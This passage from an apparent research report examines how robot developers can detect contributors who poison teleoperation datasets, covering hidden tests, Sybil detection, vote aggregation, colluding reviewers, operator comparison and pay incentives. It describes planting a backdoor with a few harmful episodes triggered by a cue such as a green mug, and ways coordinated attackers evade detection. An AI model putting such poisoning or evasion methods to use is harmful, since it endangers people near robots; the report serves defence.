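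In a second, live experiment, half of the workers turned malicious after the ninth round, and CrowdEval raised the share of tests from zero to about 70 percent almost at once. This is good evidence that a requester can detect a mass defection, but poor evidence about a lone saboteur, because CrowdEval reacts to the estimated proportion of bad workers in the whole pool. Under the rule the researchers fitted, it uses no hidden tests while that estimate is below 26 percent, so one saboteur among a hundred honest operators would never trigger any. A rival method that set the share of tests separately for each worker took six or seven rounds to detect the same defection, partly because workers came and went. Qiu and colleagues also assumed that workers couldn't recognise the tests, and left more sophisticated attackers for later research.

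For robots, a small amount of ongoing testing would probably make more sense than testing only in response to suspicion, but it is hard to say how much is needed. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) models a requester who must ration checks while a malicious worker covertly submits poor results. Each check has a cost *c*, and each poor result causes a further loss *m*. A requester who knows both values can work out how much checking is worthwhile, but with a backdoored robot, *m* could represent anything from a dropped cup to a serious injury.

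### Coming back under a new name

A bad reputation matters only if it follows the person. Some contributors whom Scale AI had caught came back, and anyone who buys an account with a good record can skip the waiting period.

The standard remedy is to tie each account to a real person. *AVeCQ* (Damle, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a registration authority certifies workers before they can take tasks. Workers stay anonymous to requesters but carry a score based on their whole history, and the system detects anyone who tries to reuse an older, better score after a bad rating. The paper proves several security properties and measures the speed and cost of a prototype, but it does not study whether people could register with borrowed or stolen documents.

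One person may also run several accounts at once, known as Sybil accounts. The survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes this mainly as fraud for profit, and most defences look for accounts that copy one another. Yuan, Li and colleagues, in *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, score each pair of accounts by how often they give the same answer, counting a match as 1 and a mismatch as −1. They multiply the average by a reliability factor that depends on *n*, the number of questions both accounts answered:

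*R* = 2 / (1 + *θ*^(−*n*)) − 1

With *θ* set to 1.3, *R* is 0.13 for one shared question and 0.37 for three. The system groups similar accounts and uses hidden tests to find the bad groups, which takes fewer tests than checking each account separately. It identified Sybil accounts effectively on real datasets, even when they varied their answers a little.

A careful saboteur could avoid this by never letting two accounts do the same task, because *R* is zero when *n* is zero. Yuan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who adapt to the detection. Wang's *Quality control and cost management in crowdsourcing* addresses such attackers by disguising the hidden tests, and evaluates the method on real and synthetic data. But Wang's attackers want to be paid without labelling honestly, whereas a saboteur might do excellent work on every account apart from one harmful episode on each. Personal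 habits, such as squeezing an empty gripper, might reveal that the same person operates several accounts, though none of these studies tested this on robot data.

### Limiting what newcomers can supply

Limiting how many of a newcomer's episodes enter the training data helps against both late defection and new accounts, because a saboteur has to wait longer or open more accounts. The developer can still pay for everything the newcomer records and store the surplus until trust builds.

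If each newcomer could contribute at most 20 episodes, a saboteur would need ten accounts to poison 1 percent of a 20,000-episode dataset. The limit would have to be very strict for a small dataset, because three poisoned episodes were enough to disable Bühler and Schutera's robot. A developer fine-tuning on a few hundred episodes would do better to use only episodes from contributors with a long record.

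None of these studies tested such limits. A newcomer who stays within the overall limit could still supply most of the data for a rare object or task, so developers should also limit each person's share of those episodes. They would have to limit each vendor's share as well, because a vendor could spread poisoned files across hundreds of invented names, each within the personal limit.

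## Can contributors' work be checked against one another's?

Hidden tests need a known right answer, and most robot demonstrations don't have one. A developer can instead compare contributors' work. This is easiest with judgements, where several reviewers can vote on whether an episode is safe, or several labellers on which instruction fits it. Operators' movements need a different kind of comparison.

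### Voting and the Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote counts everyone's answer equally and picks the most common one. The Dawid-Skene model (1979) gives more weight to people who seem more accurate. It estimates each person's error rates and the correct answers together, using only the answers people gave.

When reviewers judge whether an episode is harmful, each has two unknown accuracy rates, the chance of calling a harmful episode harmful and the chance of calling a safe one safe. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a calculation with two alternating steps. The first uses the current estimates of the reviewers' accuracy rates to calculate how likely each episode is to be harmful. The second uses those probabilities to recalculate the accuracy rates. The computer repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing appreciably.

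A small example shows how this can overturn a majority. To keep it simple, give each reviewer a single accuracy and assume that harmful and safe episodes are equally common. Reviewers A, B and C judge ten episodes. They all agree on three. B disagrees with the other two on three more, C does so on another three, and A does so on the tenth. Going by the majority, A was right nine times out of ten, and B and C seven times each. The odds that A is right about the tenth episode are therefore

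(0.9/0.1) × (0.3/0.7) × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.65

The probability that A is right is now 62 percent, so A's answer is the most likely one. Recalculating the accuracies gives about 0.90 for A and 0.63 for B and C, which raises the probability that A is right to about 75 percent.

*Confident in the Crowd* (Burke and Klein, 2021) compared such methods on simulated workers. Ordinary workers were right about 60 percent of the time, experts 85 percent, and adversaries 15 percent. Majority voting answered 71 percent of the questions correctly, and weighting workers by their past agreement with the group raised this to 78 percent. Methods that also calculated a confidence level for each answer did better still. They also cost less, because they collected another answer only when the existing ones left too much doubt.

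These methods work for careless reviewers, whose mistakes are mostly independent and tend to cancel out, but they fail when everyone makes the same mistake. If the reviewers of the tea recordings had also thought that blowing on a cup was normal, they would all have passed those episodes, and the model would have rated them as excellent reviewers.

### How a coordinated minority can win

Burke and Klein's adversaries were easy to discount because they were usually wrong. A cleverer group would answer honestly most of the time and lie together about a few chosen episodes. Suppose two conspirators have earned an estimated accuracy of 0.95 in this way, while three honest reviewers have 0.7 each. All three honest reviewers call an episode harmful, and both conspirators call it safe. The odds that it is safe are then

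(0.95/0.05)² ÷ (0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 28

The model concludes with 97 percent confidence that the episode is safe. A simple majority vote would have got it right.

Miao and colleagues used optimisation to design an attack that changes as many final answers as possible while keeping the malicious workers' estimated reliability high. These workers therefore agree with the honest ones wherever the result would be hard to overturn. The researchers added simulated attackers to three real sets of crowd answers. In one set, 64 workers had judged whether people in photographs were smiling from enjoyment, with about eight answers per photograph. When 27 percent of the workers were malicious, the attack changed the result for nearly half of the photographs. Two malicious workers giving 250 answers each changed the result for more than 10 percent. Workers who simply contradicted everyone else had little effect.

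The attack changed at most about 2 percent of the results in another set, which had 20 answers per item. The extra answers probably helped, but the task was also different, so it's unclear how much. In the main tests, the attacker knew every honest answer and how the answers would be combined. A freelance reviewer would rarely know that much, but a vendor that employs all the reviewers would. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* describes an attack for when the attacker doesn't know how answers are combined.

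Reviewers might also give numbers, such as a safety score from 0 to 100. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked two methods that combine numerical answers. One takes an average that gives more weight to workers whose earlier answers were close to the group's result. The malicious workers kept their answers within the range of the honest ones, so that no single value looked extreme, and did not attack items whose results they were unlikely to shift.

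In one of the datasets, 38 workers rated the emotion in short texts on a scale from −100 to 100. With 10 percent malicious workers, the average squared error on the targeted texts was 93.69, so the typical shift was a little under 10 points on the 200-point scale. An attacker could use a shift of that size to push a borderline episode over an acceptance threshold, but probably could not make an obviously dangerous one look safe.

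Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. One sorts the answers to each item by size, divides them into four or five groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. The other removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. Both reduced the damage, and removing workers reduced it more, but this defence requires the developer to know how many workers are malicious. It could also remove an honest reviewer who is the only one to notice a real danger, because that reviewer has a lot of influence on the result.

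When harm is rare and serious, it may be better to recheck any episode that draws a single objection than to require a majority. Suppose three reviewers watch each episode, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of recognising a harmful one. At least two of them will object to only half of the harmful episodes, but at least one will object to 87.5 percent. If each reviewer also objects to 2 percent of the safe episodes by mistake, the developer would have to recheck about 120 episodes in a dataset of 2,000, which would take half an hour at 15 seconds each. Conspirators could not outvote an honest objection under this rule, though they could waste the developer's time with false ones.

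### Methods built for adversaries

To find the conspirators themselves, a developer could score each person by how well other people's answers predict theirs. Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues tested this method on medical questions in *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (2016), adding simulated adversaries who gave the wrong answer with a set probability. The adversaries scored worst when they were wrong half the time, which amounts to guessing. Someone who was always wrong scored about as well as someone who was always right, because both are perfectly predictable. The score is therefore better at finding cheats who answer at random than those who consistently give wrong answers.

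Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, use how often each pair of people agree to identify adversaries. If there are *K* possible answers, the Dawid-Skene model describes each honest person with a *K* × *K* table of error rates, so an honest person's rates of agreement with everyone else must be a mixture of at most *K*² basic patterns. The method looks for a group of people who fit such a mixture and treats the others as adversaries.

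It relies on several assumptions:

- Honest people make independent mistakes, behave consistently and do better than chance.
- There are more than *K*² honest people with distinct error rates.
- The adversaries can see the items and conspire with one another, but cannot see the honest answers.
- The developer either trusts one particular person or knows that most people are honest.

The method needs at least five honest reviewers when there are two possible answers, harmful and safe. It needs at least 101 honest labellers when there are ten possible instructions, and only a large project would have that many.

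In one simulation, 60 people each answered about a fifth of 5,000 questions, which had three possible answers. The adversaries attacked a set of questions as a group, all giving the same wrong answer to half of them and the correct answer to the rest. The method identified the adversaries almost perfectly. With one trusted person, it often worked even when most people were adversaries. On six real datasets with simulated adversaries, it usually gave more accurate final answers than the methods it was compared with, though its accuracy dipped on some datasets when only 10 percent of the people were adversaries.

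The results were worse when adversaries imitated honest people's ordinary mistakes on the items they weren't attacking. When 30 percent of the people were adversaries who corrupted only a small share of the items, the method put everyone in one group and detected no adversaries. If reviewers conspired only to pass five harmful episodes in a dataset of 2,000, or 0.25 percent, this method would classify them as honest.

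### Workers rate one another and the manager checks a few

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies a setting that fits demonstrations more closely. Workers rate items made by other workers, and the project manager, who wants to keep the best items, rates a few as well. Each item needs only a quality between 0 and 1, not a single right answer.

| Symbol | Meaning |
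|---|---|
| *n* | The number of workers, and also the number of items |
| *α* | The share of workers who rate reliably |
| *β* | The share of items the manager wants to keep |
| *ε* | How far the average quality of the kept items may fall below that of the truly best ones |
| *k* | The number of items each worker rates |
| *k*₀ | The number of items the manager rates |

Reliable workers must make independent errors and rank the items in roughly the same order as the manager would, though some may be harsher than others. The rest may do anything, including conspire with full knowledge of how the reliable workers behave. They may even be the majority. The theorem states that the manager can still choose a good set of items, with at least 99 percent probability, if *k* and *k*₀ are large enough. Up to constants and logarithms, the requirements are

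*k* ≥ 1/(*βα*³*ε*⁴)  and  *k*₀ ≥ 1/(*βε*²)

Neither depends on *n*. If a project doubles its workers and its items, nobody has to do more rating than before.

The method starts from a table with a row for each worker and a column for each item. Most of the table is empty, and two workers will rarely have rated the same items, so comparing workers in pairs would not work. But if the reliable workers rated everything, they would choose nearly the same best items, so their completed rows would look alike. The algorithm fills in the table by choosing a set of favourite items for each worker that fits the worker's ratings, while limiting how many different patterns the rows can contain. It also gives every worker the same maximum number of favourites, because a spammer who praised half of the items could otherwise gain too much influence.

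A table filled in this way may contain several large groups of similar rows, and some of these groups may come from conspirators. At most 1/*α* separate groups can be as large as the reliable one. The algorithm uses the manager's own ratings to decide which rows to trust, then combines those rows into a final selection.

The manager's ratings are essential if fewer than half of the workers are reliable. Conspirators could then praise bad items just as consistently as the reliable workers praise good ones, and the workers' ratings alone would not show which group was reliable. The manager should rate last so that the conspirators can't adapt to the manager's choices.

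The table below evaluates the two formulas without their constants and logarithms, so it shows how the work grows, not how many ratings a real project would need.

| Reliable workers (*α*) | Share kept (*β*) | Allowed loss (*ε*) | Term for each worker | Term for the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 39,000 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 22,000 | 110 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 310,000 | 200 |
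| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2,400 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 630,000 | 800 |

The manager's task looks feasible, since watching 200 episodes at 15 seconds each takes 50 minutes. Steinhardt and colleagues show that the manager's requirement is close to the smallest possible. The workers' task looks impractical, because 39,000 ratings at the same speed would take each worker about 160 hours. Halving the share of reliable workers, which a saboteur might do by opening fake accounts, multiplies the workers' term by eight, and halving the allowed loss multiplies it by sixteen.

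Robot projects also have far fewer reviewers than episodes. With *m* items and *n* workers, the number of ratings required from each worker grows by a further factor of *m*/*n*, which is 200 for ten reviewers and 2,000 episodes. Nobody can give 39,000 separate ratings to 2,000 episodes, let alone 200 times as many, so the theorem offers no useful guarantee at that size. The method might still work in practice with far fewer ratings. Steinhardt and colleagues say their figure for workers is probably not optimal, and they hope for one closer to 200 ratings per worker in the first row of the table.

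The guarantee covers average quality, so a better bound would not solve the problem of rare harm. If the manager keeps 2,000 episodes and five of them have a quality of 0 when they could have had 1, the average falls by only 0.0025. Setting *ε* that low with *β* at 0.5 would raise the manager's own term to 320,000, and watching every episode would be much quicker. Peer rating with spot checks is a promising way to keep large amounts of bad work out of a dataset, even when many of the raters are dishonest, but it gives little protection against a backdoor made from a handful of episodes.

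### Comparing operators' movements

Voting does not work for the movements themselves. If one operator reaches around the left side of a cup and another around the right, the average of their paths goes through the cup. Developers can instead compare features of the movements, such as their speed, when the hand grips, or which side it approaches from. They also need several operators to record the same task, or they can't tell whether a difference comes from the operator or the task.

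Having three operators record every episode is expensive. At 30 seconds each, 2,000 episodes contain about 17 hours of data, which would cost about $17,000 at Encord's top price of $1,000 an hour. With three operators recording each episode, the total would rise to 50 hours and $50,000. The developer can also train on the extra recordings, so the added money pays for training data as well as security.

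Honest operators differ a great deal even on the same task. *Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tried to recognise people from the way they steered. Using one second of movement at a time, the system identified the operator correctly 70 percent of the time in a virtual-reality task with ten people, two of them left-handed, and 81 percent of the time on recordings of surgical training tasks. In *TRIP-Bag* (2026), which describes a portable teleoperation system, each participant brought the robot's two arms together in a different area while splitting an egg. One participant's area also differed between locations, largely because the height and position of the equipment changed their posture.

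Experience also makes a difference. In *I3L (2026)*, three operators with varying experience corrected a robot that was learning to hang up mugs. In the first round, one operator was in control for 35 percent of the work, compared with 16 percent for each of the others.

Unusual movements can still be useful for training. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared two experienced and two inexperienced operators who had used RoboTurk to put a square nut on a rod in simulation. The inexperienced operators' demonstrations lasted almost twice as long. A developer needed 1.55 times as many of them as of the experienced operators' to reach the same success rate when the robot had 25 seconds per attempt, but only 1.11 times as many when it had 100 seconds. Most of the gap on this task was therefore due to slowness. On a second task, moving a can, most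 of the gap remained when the robot had more time.

Mixing different operators' work can make a dataset less useful for training. A dataset with half its demonstrations from experienced operators and half from inexperienced ones needed 13 percent more demonstrations than the separate value of each half would predict. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds per attempt, policies trained on the mixture succeeded 47 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for policies trained only on the inexperienced operators' work. A developer who hires more operators to compare their work may therefore need more data to get an equally good robot. These results come from four people and two simulated tasks, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

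### Estimating each operator's skill

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, apply the idea behind Dawid-Skene to demonstrations. Their method, ILEED, trains a policy and estimates each operator's skill at the same time. When there is a fixed list of possible actions, it assumes that operator *i* chooses action *a* in state *s* with probability

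*ρᵢ* · π(*a* | *s*) + (1 − *ρᵢ*) / (number of possible actions)

Here π is the best policy and *ρᵢ* is the operator's skill, which ranges from 0 (acting at random) to 1 (following the best policy exactly). For continuous robot movements, lower skill means a wider scatter around the best action. The method can also model skill as varying with the situation, so an operator can be good at washing dishes and bad at vacuuming.

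One simulated test, set in a room with moving obstacles, combined data from one good demonstrator with data from nine who acted almost at random. ILEED scored 0.91 out of 1, and ordinary imitation learning scored 0.18. On human recordings of the square-nut task, ILEED raised the average success rate over seven combinations of operators from 61.6 to 66.4 percent. When all six operators' data were used together, both methods reached 78 percent.

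ILEED can find one good demonstrator among nine bad ones because the nine don't agree with one another. If all nine made the same harmful movement, they would look like the experts. The method assumes that a poor demonstrator is noisy, but a saboteur may be precise and wrong. It also assumes that each person follows one fixed policy, and its theory requires every demonstrator to visit every kind of state. If only the saboteur has recorded a scene with the green mug from the earlier example, their work on it can't be compared with anyone else's. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of poor performance is simple and that states few demonstrators reach can cause problems.

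### A left-handed operator and a saboteur

These comparisons can lead to accusations against the wrong person. In an invented example, ten operators each record 200 episodes of picking up a cup. One operator is honest and left-handed. Another is a saboteur who behaves normally in 195 episodes and makes a harmful detour in the other five.

Suppose the right-handed operators approach the cup from 10 cm right of its centre on average, and their individual averages have a standard deviation of 2 cm. The left-handed operator approaches from 10 cm left of centre, which is ten standard deviations from the group's mean. If each of the saboteur's five detours is 12 cm wide, they shift the saboteur's average by 0.3 cm. A check that compares operators' averages would flag the left-handed operator and miss the saboteur.

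Comparing each episode with the same operator's other episodes works better. The left-handed operator is consistent, so this check doesn't flag them for being left-handed. If the saboteur's normal path varies with a standard deviation of 3 cm, a 12 cm detour is about 3.3 standard deviations from their average, even after accounting for the wider spread the five detours cause. Suppose the developer checks 20 independent features and reviews every episode that is more than three standard deviations from the operator's average on any of them. If the features are normally distributed, about 105 honest episodes will also be flagged by chance. A reviewer could watch these and the five harmful ones in under half an hour. Real movements probably produce more extreme values than a normal distribution, so there would be more false alarms.

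The same check would miss a detour of 5 cm, which might be enough to bring a knife too close to somebody's hand. It would also miss an operator who had the harmful habit from the first day, because the habit would be part of that operator's normal behaviour. A comparison with the group might find the habit, but a reviewer would then have to decide whether it was harmful or just different. Developers therefore need to compare operators both with their own earlier work and with the group, and should watch the video when either comparison shows something unusual.

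| Check | Honest left-handed operator | Saboteur with five harmful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's average against the group's | Flagged | Missed |
| Each episode against the operator's own average | Not flagged | Flagged if the movement is unusual enough |
| Estimated skill, as in ILEED | Possibly a low score | A high score |
| Other operators rate the video | Accepted | Caught if the harm is visible and a rater objects |
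| Other operators record the same scene | A visible but harmless difference | Exposed if the developer picks the right scene |

The entries are inferences from how the methods work, since none of these studies tested them on a saboteur.

The developer may be able to afford to have other operators record the same scene if it does this only for rare scenes. If the green mug appears in just five episodes, all by one person, two others could record five each with the same mug. Comparing the episodes would show that only the first operator makes the detour. The new episodes would also weaken the backdoor, because the share of episodes with the mug that are harmful would fall from 100 to 33 percent. But the developer has to recognise which scenes are rare. It could find an unusual mug from a list of objects, but not a cue such as an ordinary mug with its handle turned to the left, and there are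 too many such combinations to record them all again.

The extra operators should come from a different vendor where possible. Operators at one company may have learned the same bad habit from the same trainer, and a dishonest vendor could tell all of them to make the same detour.

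## Can pay and other incentives make sabotage not worth it?

Incentives might stop people from recording harmful episodes, while comparing contributors' work helps a developer find those episodes after they are recorded. Most of the evidence on incentives comes from online jobs such as proofreading, but one field experiment offered incentives to people operating a real robot.

### A robot in a university café

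In *RoboCrowd*, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) put a two-armed robot in a university café for two weeks and let people with a university card operate it. Users moved a pair of small arms by hand, and the robot's arms copied the movements behind a plexiglass screen. Nobody received wages, but 231 people recorded 817 episodes.

The incentives were sweets, interesting tasks and a leaderboard. On the first day, users could pick up Hi-Chews or Tootsie Rolls from separate bins. In a separate survey, 13 of 16 people preferred Hi-Chews, and the café's users spent twice as long picking those up. In a later set-up, the same sweet was available loose in a bin or inside a closed Ziploc bag, and users spent 4.2 times as long on the bag. Mirchandani and colleagues attribute this to the appeal of a harder task, but part of the difference is probably because opening a bag, taking out a sweet and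 closing the bag again takes longer than lifting one out of a bin.

People who looked at the leaderboard recorded more demonstrations than others, and better ones on average. This doesn't show that the leaderboard improved anyone's work, because users chose whether to look at it. The most motivated users may have been the most likely to look, and frequent users had more chances to. Cheating would also have been easy, because users marked their own attempts as successes or failures. They earned 10 points for an easy task and 20 for a difficult one.

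Users spent 36.1 percent of their time on free play, such as trying to unwrap a sweet with the grippers. This seems to have been harmless curiosity, but it shows that these incentives only loosely controlled what people did. The researchers had to label every moment of the recordings by hand to separate play from work.

They then trained policies on expert demonstrations alone, on a mixture of expert and crowd data, and on the mixture followed by fine-tuning on expert data. The mixture excluded the free play but included attempts of any quality.

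| Task | Experts only | Mixture | Mixture, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Chew | 37.5% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Tootsie Roll | 42.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Hershey's Kiss | 20% | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hi-Chew from the bin, later scene | 20% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Jelly beans from a dispenser (partial score) | 48.9 | 8.9 | 19.7 |
| Hi-Chew from the bag (partial score) | 5.4 | 17.1 | 22.1 |

Adding the crowd's recordings lowered the success rate on four of the six tasks. Fine-tuning brought three of these back to about the expert level or above it, but not the jelly bean task, for which the crowd's recordings were especially varied. Each figure comes from 40 trials, so the fall from 37.5 to 27.5 percent is only four successes and could be chance. The sweets attracted people to the robot, but some of them were still careless, and some trained robots copied their habit of grabbing several sweets at once.

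### Paying by the hour, the episode or the score

Commercial contributors usually work for money, so a developer or vendor can change what it pays for. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. Some could earn another dollar by finding 75 percent of the mistakes that other workers had found. Workers offered this bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those offered no bonus. Paying the extra dollar unconditionally worked equally well but cost $1.50 per worker, compared with $0.97 for the conditional bonus.

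In later tests, there was little effect from a five-cent bonus or from one that required workers to find every mistake the others had found. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports that the size of a bonus alone changed neither quality nor effort. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus in one such experiment was four times the basic pay, so workers may already have been trying as hard as they could.

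Even ordinary pay rewards quality to some extent, because workers fear rejection. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed the 50 cents to anyone who found a single mistake, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes. Fear of rejection may also explain why an unconditional rise improved the proofreading, whereas Mason and Watts (2009) found that higher pay led people to complete more tasks but not to do them better. If workers aren't sure what a requester will accept, a larger payment gives them more reason to be careful. Mason and Watts also found that paying by quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent payment for each piece.

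Bonuses didn't improve every kind of work. Workers transcribing heavily accented speech got about three quarters of the words right with or without one, apparently because they were already doing their best. It is unclear whether teleoperation is more like proofreading or transcription. Ho and colleagues suggest running a small trial at fixed pay and checking whether people who spend longer do better work. This check could mislead a robot developer, because unskilled operators tend to take longer. Offering a bonus to a random half of the operators would be a better test.

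Each way of paying also invites its own kind of cheating. The entries below are inferences, since none of these experiments involved a saboteur.

| Pay depends on | How a cheat might respond | What a saboteur would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | Work slowly or leave the robot idle | Nothing |
| Accepted episodes | Rush, or repeat the easiest version of the task | Pay for any episodes that reviewers reject |
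| Measured quality | Learn which movements score well | Part of the bonus, if the score reflects the harm |

A saboteur who records 200 good episodes and three harmful ones would lose at most 1.5 percent of their pay under the second scheme, even if reviewers rejected all three. The third scheme could cost them more, but only if its score detects harm. Scoring by smoothness favoured the defective demonstrations in Bedi's experiment, so a bonus based on smoothness would reward people who record defective demonstrations.

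Some platforms pay extra for novel data. BitRobot, a network that collects robot data and tracks contributions on a blockchain, scores each clip by how much new information it adds, according to Valliani's *How BitRobot Crowdsources Real-World Data for Embodied AI, with Jonathan Victor* (2026). Another such company, PrismaX, proposed a similar rule for first-person video in *The Base Layer for Multimodal Gen AI*. Contributors would earn more of its digital tokens for a clip that differs from the most similar clips in the existing data, and nothing for an exact duplicate.

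Paying more for novel episodes is a sensible way to discourage people from selling the same hour of data twice. But a saboteur whose backdoor is triggered by an unusual green mug might also earn the premium for every harmful episode, so a developer who pays for novelty should review the most novel episodes first.

### Paying reviewers for informative agreement

Paying reviewers by the episode gives them a reason to press "accept" without watching. Peer prediction, a family of payment rules designed for this problem, pays each reviewer according to how well their reports statistically match other people's, so nobody needs to know the right answer.

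Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, analyse a simple version. Two reviewers, A and B, judge the same episodes. For each pair of answers *x* and *y*, the developer calculates how often A said *x* while B said *y*, and subtracts how often that would happen if their answers were unrelated:

payment to A = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*, *y*) − *P*(*x*) · *P*(*y*)|

Suppose A and B each watch the same 100 episodes. They both accept 60, both reject 20, and disagree on the other 20, with each rejecting ten that the other accepts. Each accepts 70 percent, so if their answers were unrelated, they would both accept 49 percent of the episodes. They actually both accept 60 percent, a gap of 0.11. The gap is also 0.11 for each of the other three combinations (both reject, only A rejects, only B rejects), and half the total of the four gaps is 0.22. At $100 per unit, A earns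 $22.

The table shows what A would earn by behaving differently. B answers honestly in every row except the last.

| What A does | A's payment |
|---|---|
| Watches and answers honestly | $22.00 |
| Accepts everything without watching | $0 |
| Answers at random | About $4 on average, by luck |
| Gives the opposite of every honest answer | $22.00 |
| Answers honestly but accepts two bad episodes that B rejects | $19.20 |
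| Also notices five real dangers that B misses | $19.00 |
| Agrees with B to reject every second episode, without watching | $50.00 |

The rule works well against the lazy reviewer but much less well against one who lets two harmful episodes through for a friend, because doing so costs only $2.80. The unusually careful reviewer in the sixth row loses more, $3.00, for seeing dangers that B overlooked. A developer who used this rule would therefore need to pay separately for objections that turn out to be right.

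Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that telling the truth is an approximate equilibrium. No self-interested worker can raise their expected pay by more than a small amount *ε* by doing anything else if the others are truthful, whatever the adversaries do. If all self-interested workers are truthful, they also earn within *ε* of the most they could with any other strategies, and strictly more than if they answered without looking. The proof assumes that these workers base each answer only on what they saw in that item, so it doesn't cover the arrangement in the last row, which reviewers employed by the same vendor could easily make.

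The size of *ε* depends on how many workers are adversaries. If *n* is the number of workers and *α* is the share who are adversaries, the simple rule has an error of

*ε* = 4(1 + 1/(*n* − 1)) · *α*

plus a term that shrinks as the number of items grows. With one adversary among 20 workers this comes to 0.21, almost as much as the honest reviewer's entire payment of 0.22. That is a worst case, and a single adversary would usually do less damage to the incentives, but the guarantee is then too weak to be useful.

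A more elaborate rule estimates the reviewers' pattern of agreement in a way that a few adversaries can't distort much. Its error approaches zero as workers and items increase. The proof requires every pair of reviewers to be statistically alike and allows at most one adversary per 900 workers. A version based on the Dawid-Skene model allows fewer than one per 2,700 workers. These limits come from an earlier theorem on learning from corrupted data, so better learning methods would relax them.

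An experiment with real workers gives some support for basing pay on how workers' answers compare with their peers'. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) found that workers did best when their pay depended on predicting what others would answer. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), this scheme and a penalty for disagreement each added almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08. The gain is modest, and the experiment tested accuracy rather than resistance to adversaries.

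Peer prediction applies to judgements, so it could improve episode review. It is a poor way to pay the operators who record the episodes, because rewarding them for matching each other's movements would discourage useful variety.

### The price of a bribe

A simple model shows how pay could deter an operator who considers a bribe and cares only about money. Let *R* be the outside reward for sabotage, *P* the chance of getting caught, *V* the future earnings the operator would then lose, and *D* any deposit they would forfeit. Sabotage pays when

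*R* > *P* · (*V* + *D*)

Suppose reviewers have a 2 percent chance of catching each harmful episode, and the operator records ten. The sampling formula used earlier puts the chance of catching at least one at 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If *V* is $3,000 and *D* is $200, the bribe has to exceed about $585, which is less than Encord's top price for one hour of data.

| Chance of catching each episode | Harmful episodes | Future earnings (*V*) | Deposit (*D*) | Sabotage pays above |
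|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | $3,000 | $200 | $585 |
| 2% | 10 | $3,000 | none | $549 |
| 2% | 10 | none | $200 | $37 |
| 2% | 3 | $3,000 | $200 | $188 |
| 10% | 10 | $3,000 | $200 | $2,084 |
| 10% | 3 | $3,000 | $200 | $867 |

The $200 deposit raises the minimum bribe that would make sabotage worthwhile by only $37, because the operator probably won't be caught. Better detection has a much larger effect. Raising the chance of catching each harmful episode from 2 to 10 percent brings the minimum bribe to $2,084. Reaching that figure at the old catch rate would take a deposit of about $8,400 from every operator. If reviewers recognise half of the harmful episodes they watch, they need to watch 20 percent of the data instead of 4 percent to reach the higher rate. For 10,000 episodes of 15 seconds each, that adds less than seven hours of work.

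Higher wages also help, because they give operators more to lose. Suppose a vendor pays $100 a month more than its operators could earn elsewhere, and the operators expect to stay for two years. The extra pay adds $2,400 to *V* and about $440 to the threshold. It also costs $2,400 per operator, so it makes little sense as a security measure alone, though it might help the vendor keep skilled people.

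A *V* of $3,000 is probably high. It equals ten to twelve months' pay for the people in Manila who monitor Tokyo's shop robots, and *V* should include only the difference between that pay and what they would earn in their next job. Somebody who could find similar work within a week, or return under a new name, has much less to lose. On the last day of a contract, *V* may be close to zero, as in the third row.

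The model also leaves out conscience and the fear of prosecution, both of which would make a person demand more money to commit sabotage. But someone who badly underestimates the chance of getting caught will accept less than the model predicts.

### Saboteurs who don't want the money

Some people might sabotage a robot because of a grudge or a cause, or because a government employs them to do it. Let *G* be the value that a person places on the sabotage itself, and let *w* be how much they care about each dollar. They go ahead when

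*G* + *w* · (*R* − *P* · (*V* + *D*)) > 0

If *w* is zero, the payment term disappears, so no wage, bonus or deposit makes a difference, and the contributor will sabotage the data whenever *G* is above zero. Incentives can also fail to deter people who do care about money. Someone who would give up $5,000 for the satisfaction of harming the company needs no bribe, and at the 18 percent chance of detection used above, they would have to risk losing more than $27,000 before sabotage stopped being worth it to them.

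Schoenebeck and colleagues recognise this limit. They write that adversarial workers are "unlikely to respond to monetary incentives", and they leave detecting and punishing them to future research. PrismaX is more confident, saying in its paper that its checks make sabotage extremely challenging, partly because a successful attack would have to be cheaper than recording real video. That is a good argument about people who submit junk to earn tokens, but it doesn't apply to a saboteur who is willing to spend more effort than an honest contributor.

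Pay can still help indirectly if a developer offers reviewers a bounty for each harmful episode that a second check confirms. This would raise *P* for every kind of saboteur. It would also prevent damage by those who don't mind getting caught, provided the developer removes the episodes before training. But an operator and a reviewer could plant a harmful episode together and share the bounty. They would profit whenever the bounty exceeded what the operator lost, so a $500 bounty would be risky where operators have no deposit and are about to leave.

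### Who should put down a deposit?

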